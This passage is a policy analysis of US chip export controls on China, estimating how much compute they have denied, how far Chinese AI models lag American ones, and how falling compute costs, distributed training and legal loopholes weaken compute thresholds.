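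Chinese companies bought more than 10 million units of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the United States restricted it in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if smugglers provided ten times as much memory as Chinese suppliers could, Huawei would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output in 2028. Huawei could also keep building chips with ordinary memory, which are less useful but much easier to supply.

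Some of Huawei's output has depended on gaps in the controls. When engineers took apart its leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, they found processors from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. The November rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made at foreign factories.

The controls on lithography have probably had the most lasting effect. American pressure on the Netherlands since 2019 has kept ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines out of China, and Feith calls this the clearest success of the policy. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, has to use older machines and print each fine layer in several passes, which is slower and more expensive. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI doesn't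 expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

Controls on other chipmaking tools are looser. China's direct imports of these tools from the United States fell by more than 34 per cent to about $2 billion in 2025, but more came through Southeast Asia. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, three leading American toolmakers, each still made over 30 per cent of its sales in China in the 2025 financial year, according to KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* (2026).

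These tools could matter a lot by the end of the decade. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory chips. That is less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028, but up to 20 times what Huawei makes now.

### The first weeks of the new rule

Banks have reacted to the November rule faster than anyone else. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that by 25 November four loans totalling $7.8 billion to data-centre companies in Asia faced delays, extra reviews or a shortage of lenders, though no cancellations had been reported. The largest loan was $6.6 billion for Malaysian data centres whose customers include ByteDance. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause AI server shipments to Malaysia,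 Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia.

These delays affect chips that companies haven't installed yet. Existing data centres can keep serving Chinese customers until about mid-February. After that, BIS may give them licences, but it hasn't explained how it will decide.

The rule also depends on information that few people have. The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister told a newspaper in November that the ministry didn't yet have details of data centres' Chinese customers. Most operators had signed confidentiality agreements with their clients, and a company that only provides the building and power may not know who uses the servers. Under the new rule, a chip seller that can't find out has to assume the worst. That could work well against large cloud companies, which need Nvidia's next chips, but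 less well against a front company that needs only one delivery.

China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the day after BIS released the rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). A similar threat from Beijing worked in 2025, when the Trump administration shelved a rule that would have extended the blacklist to companies at least half owned by a listed one.

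### How much compute the controls have denied

ChinaTalk estimated all the compute that Chinese companies could use, in H100-equivalents, before the November rule:

| Source | Central estimate | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips, lawfully bought | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Foreign chips, smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
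| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A colleague who worked backwards from what Chinese models need for training and use got nearly the same total. More than half of it came from smuggling and rental.

Chinese companies could use about 14 per cent of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. A smaller share is in China itself. Since 2022, about 72 per cent of new AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

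How much of that gap is due to the controls depends on what China would have bought without them, which nobody knows. If it would have had a quarter of the world's compute, or 5 million H100-equivalents, the controls have denied it a little over 40 per cent of that; if it would have had a third, the figure is a little under 60 per cent. About half is a reasonable central guess, but a very rough one. ChinaTalk's range for the total would put the share denied anywhere from 4 to 64 per cent, assuming China would have had a quarter.

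The same calculation shows why rental was worth restricting. If China would have had a quarter without export controls, ending all smuggling would raise the share denied from a little over 40 per cent to just over half, while ending all rental would raise it to nearly two-thirds.

The controls should also have a larger effect on new chips than on the existing stock. If smugglers doubled their 2025 volume in 2026, Epoch's central estimates imply that they and Huawei would together add about 1.8 million H100-equivalents in China, or 8 per cent of what Nvidia alone is producing. Far more chips have got past the controls than the tens of thousands Amodei was prepared to tolerate, but the American lead in compute is still large.

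The controls have done very little to stop small buyers in China. In 2024 reporters found more than 70 dealers there offering restricted Nvidia chips, many of whom had dozens to sell each month. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together without inspection. By Epoch's central estimate, enough compute has been smuggled to fill about 41,000 clusters of that size.

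## How far a shortage of chips has held back Chinese models

The leading American AI companies have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones. Yet Chinese models have lagged by an average of only seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, with a range of four to 14 months. AI advances so quickly that even a 16-fold shortage of compute should set a country back only about a year, and copying can make up part of that. So the short lag is not good evidence that chips matter little, though some people take it that way.

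### From a compute gap to a time gap

Developers make progress by using more chips and by finding better methods. Effective compute combines the two. It is the compute that a developer would have needed to make the same model with some fixed, older method. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year. A follower has 1/*k* as much, and its own grows just as fast. The follower reaches the leader's present level after *L* years, once growth has made up the shortfall:

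*g*ᴸ = *k*, so *L* = ln *k* / ln *g*

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports an Institute for Progress estimate that a 16-fold lead in compute puts a developer about 13 months ahead. That implies a *g* of about 13, since ln 16 / ln 13 is 1.08 years. If methods improve threefold a year, the figure Scher and colleagues use, leading developers must also be increasing their compute a little more than fourfold a year.

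| Compute shortfall | Delay at 3-fold growth a year | Delay at 13-fold growth | Delay at 50-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7.6 months | 3.2 months | 2.1 months |
| 5 times | 17.6 months | 7.5 months | 4.9 months |
| 16 times | 30 months | 13 months | 8.5 months |
| 100 times | 50 months | 21.5 months | 14 months |

The threefold column describes a follower that learns better methods but never gets more chips. A follower whose compute is also growing catches up much sooner.

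At the current rate, each doubling of the shortage adds about three months. Export controls have perhaps denied China half of the compute it would otherwise have had, which by this formula has added about three months to its lag. That figure is very rough, since the range given earlier for the compute denied, 4 to 64 per cent, would put the added delay anywhere between a week and five months. Taking away all the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, over a third of their total, would add about two months.

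The lag can get shorter without the lead getting weaker. If AI research sped up until effective compute grew 50-fold a year, a 16-fold lead would equal a lag of eight and a half months instead of 13. The leader would still have 16 times as much compute, and would get more done in each of those months.

Both numbers in the formula are uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold lead with one to two years, which implies that effective compute grows only three- to tenfold a year. The size of the shortfall depends on which companies are compared, since companies rather than countries train models. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts Google's share of the world's advanced compute at about 15 per cent, OpenAI's at 5 to 10 per cent and DeepSeek's at barely 1 per cent. By the formula, the gap between OpenAI and DeepSeek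 would be worth seven and a half to 11 months.

A shortage of chips also does damage that the lag doesn't measure. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) points out that export controls affect a whole industry more easily than a single training run. A country short of chips can still gather enough to train one very good model, but it then has fewer left for experiments and for serving customers.

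### How far behind Chinese models are

Published estimates range from six weeks to ten months, partly because they measure different things. The estimates below come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*; the Norwegian researcher Håvard Tveit Ihle, as described in Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*; and *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026).

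| Comparison | Date | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, general ability | October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Chinese and American models, published tests | First half of 2026 | 4 to 6 months | Ihle, in Hindustan Times |
| Chinese and American models, secret tests | First half of 2026 | 8 to 10 months | Ihle, in Hindustan Times |
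| Kimi K3 and American models, Artificial Analysis index | July 2026 | About 1.5 months | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3 and American models, Epoch's index | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months | scaling01 |
| Open and closed models, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

The best open-weight models are now mostly Chinese, so comparing open models with closed ones is nearly the same as comparing the two countries.

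Epoch's general figures are based on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Epoch estimates how hard each test is and how sharply it separates good models from slightly better ones, then gives each model the score that best predicts its results. The lag is the time since a closed model first reached the best open model's current score.

Measuring the lag by looking backwards like this can make the follower seem closer than it is. According to Epoch AI, open models in early 2026 were four months and eight points behind, and the leading score has been rising by 14 points a year. An open model improving at that pace would need nearly seven months to gain eight points. The scores are also imprecise. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April, with a margin of error from 148 to 159. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released three days later, scored 158, which is within that range.

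The choice of tests matters even more. Kimi K3 looked almost level with American models on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, but more than half of that index was agent tasks and short coding problems. scaling01 notes that K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model, on the difficult mathematics problems in FrontierMath. He expected Chinese developers to match Claude Mythos Preview's general ability 8.5 to 11 months after its release, although GLM-5.3 came close to it in hacking in less than five months.

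Ihle measures the lag between the first closed model to pass a given score on a test and the first open model to do so. The lag nearly doubles when the questions are secret, so published tests may understate the real gap by almost half. He suspects that Chinese developers tune their models to published tests, possibly without meaning to. A US government study in May 2026 found a gap of similar size. But secret tests can also exaggerate the gap, because testers often protect their questions by running Chinese models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty set-up lowers the score.

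All these lags are measured from public release, and American companies often hold their best models back longer than Chinese companies do. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it. For this reason, ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think the lag is shrinking, with open models catching up in half the time in each new era of AI. On the tests they chose, open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, but only 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the era of AI agents. Three eras are very few to draw a trend from, and the result depends on which model marks the start of an era. GPT-5.2 came out within weeks of Opus 4.5 and did better on the same tests, and open models took six months to match it. Cloutier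 and colleagues also still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their own work, although Kimi K3 scores higher on their tests.

By November 2026 the gap had probably widened. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* gives Artificial Analysis scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model. That is an American lead of 38 per cent, up from 17 per cent in June, when the comparison was between Fable 5 and GLM-5.2. Some of the increase is because Artificial Analysis revised its index, partly by adding tests on which Chinese models do worse, such as one that checks whether models make up facts.

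### What DeepSeek R1 did and didn't prove

DeepSeek's R1 did more than any other model to persuade people that export controls had failed. 80,000 Hours recounts that the investor Marc Andreessen called its January 2025 release AI's Sputnik moment. Many people concluded that China had caught up and that $6 million was now enough to train a leading model.

The $6 million was the cost of one training run for V3, the model R1 was built on. In its technical report, DeepSeek multiplied 2.8 million chip-hours by a rental price of $2 an hour and left out the cost of earlier experiments. Experiments usually cost far more than the final run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of that went on the final runs for the models it released.

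Comparing final training runs is fairer, and DeepSeek still looks efficient. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1 at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and o1, the OpenAI model it rivalled, at perhaps ten times as much, though the figure for o1 is a guess. DeepSeek needed less compute partly because OpenAI had already shown that this kind of training would work.

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which it trained on Nvidia's H800s, chips that the first export rule still allowed. R1 is therefore poor evidence that a developer can manage without American chips, but it does show that the chips still allowed were enough for one very good model.

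DeepSeek then struggled to repeat its success. It had planned to release its next model, R2, in May 2025. That June, Forbes Ukraine's *Реліз DeepSeek R2 затримується через дефіцит чипів Nvidia*, citing The Information, reported that DeepSeek's chief executive wasn't satisfied with R2's performance, and that Chinese cloud companies might not have enough Nvidia chips to meet demand for it. Chinese officials had also urged DeepSeek to train on Huawei's chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they never managed a successful training run, according to a Financial Times report cited in eWeek's *DeepSeek’s AI Model Launch Delayed Due to Chip Struggles*. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference.

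DeepSeek released its next major model, V4, in April 2026. The company itself judged that V4 was three to six months behind the best models, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

### Why the lag isn't longer

If a 16-fold gap in compute should put Chinese developers 13 months behind, something has brought them about six months closer. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It scored just below GPT-5, which was almost six months older and, by Epoch AI's speculative estimate, took about 11 times as much compute. With methods improving threefold a year, the compute needed to match GPT-5 would have fallen by less than half in that time. Either Moonshot had unusually good methods, or it copied a lot, or K2.5 is worse than GPT-5 in ways that the tests miss.

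Better Chinese methods probably aren't the main explanation. DeepSeek has invented some important ways to save compute, but it publishes them, so American companies can use them too. Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's analysis, sees little reason to expect developers with less compute to find new methods faster. Companies with plenty of compute came up with the transformer and the first reasoning models.

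The Institute for Progress thinks distillation explains most of the difference. It estimates that training on American models' answers gains Chinese developers about six and a half months, which 80,000 Hours likens to giving them four times as many chips. Subtracting that from 13 months leaves six and a half, almost exactly the measured lag. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 13 months depend on the growth rate. A 16-fold gap amounts to over 14 months at tenfold growth and nearly 21 at fivefold growth, in which case distillation or something else would have to explain a much larger difference.

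There is little direct evidence on distillation. Ho guesses, with low confidence, that it makes compute go several times further, but not ten times. Drawing on experience at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils, Beren says in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that developers mostly use answers copied from other models to get a model started, and that the big gains come later, from reinforcement learning. Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution researcher, told Congress in April 2026 that distillation didn't fully explain Chinese progress.

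Followers can also copy ideas. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. According to ChinaTalk, a developer who waits a few months can also buy the same specialised training data for much less. But leaders can copy followers' ideas too, and even a developer that learns a new method immediately may need three months for a new training run.

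Talent, data and money matter too, but each of them is hard to separate from chips:

- **Talent.** Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, reports that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Higher pay is one reason. Another is that researchers at Chinese companies can't try out as many ideas, because they don't have the chips.
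- **Data.** Developers in both countries train first on much the same websites, and only about 1.1 per cent of web content is in Chinese. China is further behind in the specialised data for later stages of training, which is also what distillation can replace.
- **Money.** In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Companies as poor as these might be short of chips even if the United States sold them freely. But Moonshot reportedly scrapped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia around the time of the November rule, so money can't have been its only problem.

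American chips have also kept the lag short, because some leading Chinese developers train on processors that Nvidia can't sell to China. Moonshot rents compute for training and prefers foreign suppliers, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), says that both Moonshot and Alibaba rely heavily on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is therefore weak evidence that good models don't need advanced Nvidia chips.

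### Delays in late 2026

In the autumn of 2026 American companies made distillation harder, and then in November the US government restricted chip rental. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, Anthropic says its safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects distillers to find ways around them.

Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that safeguards against distillation were partly responsible, and that the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule can't have caused much of the delay so far, because existing data centres can keep serving Chinese customers until mid-February.

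According to an anonymous source, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. That would put Kimi K4 in about the middle of 2027. By the formula, an extra six months corresponds to losing almost three-quarters of a developer's compute, which is plausible for a company that trains mostly abroad. However, Moonshot is already looking for chips in Europe, and it has started distilling from Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's become harder to copy.

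The next year should help show whether chips or distillation matters more. Chan told VOA that limits on distillation would first slow the smaller updates between major releases, because developers use the copied answers late in training. Limits on rented chips would mainly hurt the large early training runs behind new flagship models. If chips are the main constraint, Moonshot and Alibaba should also fall behind Z.ai and DeepSeek, which have been working with Huawei to train on its chips. If distillation matters more, Chinese models should lose ground even where developers keep their compute.

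ByteDance could provide another test of how much distillation helps, because its founder has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. He reportedly wants to avoid angering the White House, and thinks copying can help a company catch up but is unlikely to put it in the lead. If ByteDance's models kept up with those of Chinese rivals that distil, distillation would look less important. But ByteDance also has large clusters of Nvidia chips abroad, so a fair comparison would have to allow for how much compute each company used.

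## How fast the hardware needed for a given capability shrinks

A fixed limit on chips weakens over time even if nobody breaks it. Under the November 2026 rule, a foreign data centre can provide Chinese companies with as much compute as 758 H100s without a licence. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that GPT-5 took about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which would take that many chips two and a half years. But if better methods cut the compute needed by two-thirds each year, two years after GPT-5's release the same chips could train an equally good model in about 100 days.

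Better chips can also weaken a limit, depending on how officials write it. A limit on the number of chips allows more computing with each generation. One of Nvidia's Rubin processors, for example, does the arithmetic of about nine H100s. The November rule avoids this by limiting TPP, but inference also depends on memory and on the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold. A typical unit of compute could therefore do about 75 per cent more agent work than a year before, and a TPP limit wouldn't account for that increase.

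The compute needed to train a model to a given capability and the compute needed to run it fall at different rates, and developers can raise one to lower the other. For any training budget, there is a best balance between model size and amount of data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, note that frontier developers depart from this balance by a factor of up to 100, training smaller models on far more data. Such a model takes more compute to train than its capability requires, but less to run.

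### The cost of training

The faster the compute needed for a capability falls, the less time a developer short of chips has to wait for it. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, a developer that has 1/*k* of the leader's compute and never gets more chips waits ln *k* / ln *r* years, by the formula used earlier for Chinese models. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute would wait 4.2 years if *r* is 3 and 1.8 years if *r* is 13.

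The usual estimate of *r* for training is 3. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) gives that figure and attributes the improvement to new training techniques and better data.

Patel and Han's experiment suggests a lower rate. They trained small models on different combinations of published model designs and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Over the period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient, which is slightly less than a doubling each year.

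These were very small models, though. The largest took 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, which 16 H100s can do in about ten minutes. Patel and Han think that the main value of newer designs was to make huge training runs possible, since older designs tend to break down as they grow, and that a small experiment can't measure this. On the other hand, clean data probably helps small models more than large ones, so the gain from data may be smaller at the frontier.

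The rate is higher in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100s. Between May 2024 and 2026 they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold improvement in 82 steps, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. That is roughly four- to sixfold a year. It probably overstates progress elsewhere, because the contestants tune everything to one exact task. Still, the evaluator METR (2026) notes that the contest produced Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights that was used to train models as large as GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2.

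Eight H100s is half the number that the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep without inspection, so the treaty's chip limits alone would not restrict this kind of research.

AI could also raise *r* by doing the research itself. METR estimated that human contestants spend about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1 per cent of extra speed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already fast version. The Decoder reports that GPT-5 made no real progress, GPT-5.5 gained about 1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5 per cent. People still achieved more speed per dollar on larger budgets, but the leading companies have since released stronger models.

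### A sudden fall in loss

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, seems to show training progress speeding up sharply. A model learns to predict text during pretraining, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. The paper gives the loss of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code. Measured as log-perplexity, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to solve major open problems in mathematics.

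Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year.

Loss falls when a developer uses more compute as well as when its methods improve, so the acceleration doesn't show that *r* is now seven times as large. An outsider would need to know how much compute went into each model to separate the two effects. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and to a lesser extent to automation.

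The change may also be a one-off. The pseudonymous LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. This fits the record, since GPT-5.2's loss was little better than GPT-4's almost three years earlier. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. The blogger thezvi doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* but thinks it possible, partly because OpenAI tested the models on so little text.

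More importantly for chip controls, OpenAI forecasts in its article that AI could produce many fundamental advances in pretraining in quick succession, as soon as 2027. If *r* rose to 10 and the new methods spread, a hundredfold shortage of compute would delay a developer by two years instead of 4.2. If *r* rose to 30, the delay would be 16 months.

### The cost of running

The price of using AI has fallen much faster than the compute needed for training. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen 13-fold a year. (This is a different quantity from the 13-fold yearly growth in leading developers' effective compute.) In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6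 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) covers five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. For each score, Epoch AI found the cheapest model that could reach it at each date, counting all the text the model generated. The cost of reaching a given score fell by an average of 47 per cent a quarter.

The rate varies widely around that average. The cost fell by 39 to 43 per cent a quarter in games, or seven- to ninefold a year, and by 50 to 52 per cent a quarter in mathematics, or 16- to 19-fold a year, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*. The cost of matching a given score was falling by 66 per cent a quarter just after a model first reached it, but by only 32 per cent a quarter, or less than fivefold a year, two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that vary even more,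 from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year, for different tests and levels of ability.

Prices can fall faster than the amount of hardware needed. The first company to offer an ability can charge a high price until competitors arrive, so part of the early drop may be shrinking profit. (Epoch AI suggests this explanation but didn't test it.) Another part comes from cheaper chips, which don't help someone who can't buy any. Developers may also have trained their models for these particular tests, which would inflate their scores. The number of chips needed to run a model of a given ability has therefore probably fallen by less than 13-fold a year, but it has probably still fallen quickly.

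The waiting-time formula turns these rates into delays for someone with a hundredth of the compute or budget required:

| What gets cheaper | Yearly fall | Wait | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training small models with public methods and data | 1.9-fold | 7.3 years | Patel and Han |
| Training, general estimate | 3-fold | 4.2 years | Epoch AI |
| Training one small model in the speedrun | 4- to 6-fold | 2.6 to 3.3 years | The Decoder |
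| Using an ability that is two years old | 4.7-fold | 3 years | Pplware |
| Using AI, average | 13-fold | 1.8 years | Roodman |

The training rows apply to someone who has to build a model. Anyone who can download or steal the weights needs only the hardware to run them.

### Models on a gaming card

In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming card costing under $2,500, Nvidia's RTX 5090, could run models that matched the best in the world from six to 12 months earlier. One of these models, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with about 30 billion weights, came out in July 2025 and scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index. OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 the previous December. Better models existed by July, and GPT-5 scored 69 about a week after the Qwen3 model came out.

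Epoch AI revisited the finding in December 2025 and concluded that any frontier capability will probably be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. Newer models still fit on such cards. Qwen3.8-27B would fill almost all of the RTX 5090's 32 gigabytes of memory in its 8-bit form, but at 4 bits per weight it needs only about half as much.

The evidence does not fully support this conclusion. Epoch AI itself warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests, so the real lag may be longer. Most of the tests also consist of short questions, whereas breaking into a company's network takes many steps, and one mistake can ruin the attempt. Kimi K3, the open-weight model that finished a simulated 32-step attack once in ten tries, has about 100 times as many weights as Qwen3.8-27B. A government should probably expect a model running on a gaming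 card to give good scientific advice within a year of frontier models doing so, but it has less reason to expect equally good hacking.

### One copy or thousands

Large models need much more hardware, especially if their owner wants to run many tasks at once. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights fill 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits, or half a byte, each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a single copy needs 18 of them. (The published file is 1.6 terabytes and would need 20.) At 2025 prices, 18 H100s cost a little over $550,000. That is too much for most individuals, but not for a criminal gang that has extorted a few million dollars. A user could spend less by keeping most of the weights in ordinary server memory, but the model would run much more slowly.

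A thousand separate copies would need 18,000 H100s. They would draw more than 22 megawatts before cooling, and only a large data centre can supply that much power.

But most owners would need fewer than a thousand copies, because one copy can work on many tasks at once. Suppose each set of 18 chips can run 50 agents. Ten thousand agents would then need 3,600 chips. A cluster of 1,000 chips could run about 2,700 agents, and Scher and colleagues aren't sure that inspectors could find a cluster of that size.

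Some dangerous uses of AI require only one running copy of a model. A novice who wants help making a pathogen needs one copy to give advice for a few months, and a thousand copies would add little. The same is true of someone designing a toxic molecule or planning an attack on a particular building.

Breaking into a single organisation may take repeated attempts, but a model can make them one after another, so a shortage of chips slows the attacker but doesn't stop it. If each attempt independently has a 10 per cent chance of success, 22 attempts give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, since a competent defender would notice the early failures and respond.

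Other dangers depend on scale. A government that wants AI to read all of its citizens' messages has to process an enormous amount of text every day. A criminal group attacking thousands of companies before they can install a patch has to work on many at once. Using AI to speed up AI research takes a lot of inference, plus more chips for the experiments. Chip controls should work best against these dangers, because the users need a lot of compute continuously. Most of these users are also states or large companies, whose purchases are easier to see.

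The number of copies can still be misleading. Gupta and Reddie note that the models on Ukraine's battlefield devices have only millions of weights, about a thousand times fewer than the smallest language models. An army could therefore put one in every drone without owning a data centre.

### Compute thresholds in law

Several laws and proposals regulate AI models by the FLOP used to train them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and requires its developer to assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

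The American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would now miss many of the leading models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than that to train, and that many took far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. GPT-5 was probably below the threshold too, if Epoch AI's estimate is right.

Lawmakers could adjust the threshold, but the right direction depends on what the law is meant to cover. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a proposal to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, because the compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months. That makes sense if the law is meant to cover only the largest developers, but to cover every model with some dangerous ability, the threshold has to keep falling, as Aguirre proposed. If the compute needed for a given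 capability falls threefold each year, a model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP in October 2023 would need only about 3.7 × 10²⁴ three years later, slightly more than DeepSeek used for V3. A single threshold can't serve both purposes for long, and the lower it is, the more harmless models it covers.

Developers can also stay below a threshold on purpose. Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe four techniques that add capability while using little training compute:

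- **Fine-tuning.** The developer trains an existing model further on a small amount of well-chosen data.
- **Reuse.** The developer uses one model to help make another, for example by distillation. The compute behind the first model may not count towards the second.
- **Expansion.** The developer enlarges a trained model and carries on training, instead of starting again. Two stages of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP each would exceed 10²⁶ together but not separately.
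- **More inference.** The developer lets the model work longer on each problem. Training thresholds don't count compute used after training.

A law can close the second and third loopholes by counting the compute used for every earlier model that contributed to a new one. But the developer may not know that figure if it started from someone else's weights. The fourth loophole is harder to close because a model's capability then depends partly on how much its users are willing to spend.

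Enforcement is another weakness. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that regulators rely on figures that developers report and have no independent technical way to check them.

OpenAI has instead proposed limits based partly on loss, which developers would agree not to cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. Unlike a limit on FLOP, a limit on loss would account for better pretraining methods. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replies that loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. According to figures IT之家 gives from his article, GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index and GPT-4o scored 127. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the later o3 but was clearly less capable, so a limit on loss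 could have stopped the weaker model first.

Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including tests of finished models and auditors inside the companies. That would be more accurate than counting FLOP, but it would lose the main advantage of measuring compute, which is that an outsider can estimate it without the developer's help.

### Training across many small sites

Thresholds and inspections become harder to enforce if a developer can divide a training run among many buildings. Normally the chips in a cluster exchange results after every training step, so they sit close together and are connected by very fast links. Researchers have found that they can reduce this traffic by having each site train its own copy of the model for a hundred steps or more before the sites combine their changes and continue from the result. An ordinary internet connection can then be fast enough to link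 the sites.

The method works at modest scale. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens of text, using machines on three continents. At the usual six operations per weight per token, that comes to 6 × 10²² FLOP. DeepSeek's V3 used about 50 times as much compute, and GPT-5 perhaps 1,000 times as much.

Even a modest number of small clusters would be a problem for the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. One unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s would take two years to reach the treaty's main limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but eight working together could reach it in about three months. If distance halved their efficiency, 15 clusters could do it in about the same time. Completing a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's in 100 days would take 22 clusters at full efficiency, and one the size of GPT-5's would take more than 400.

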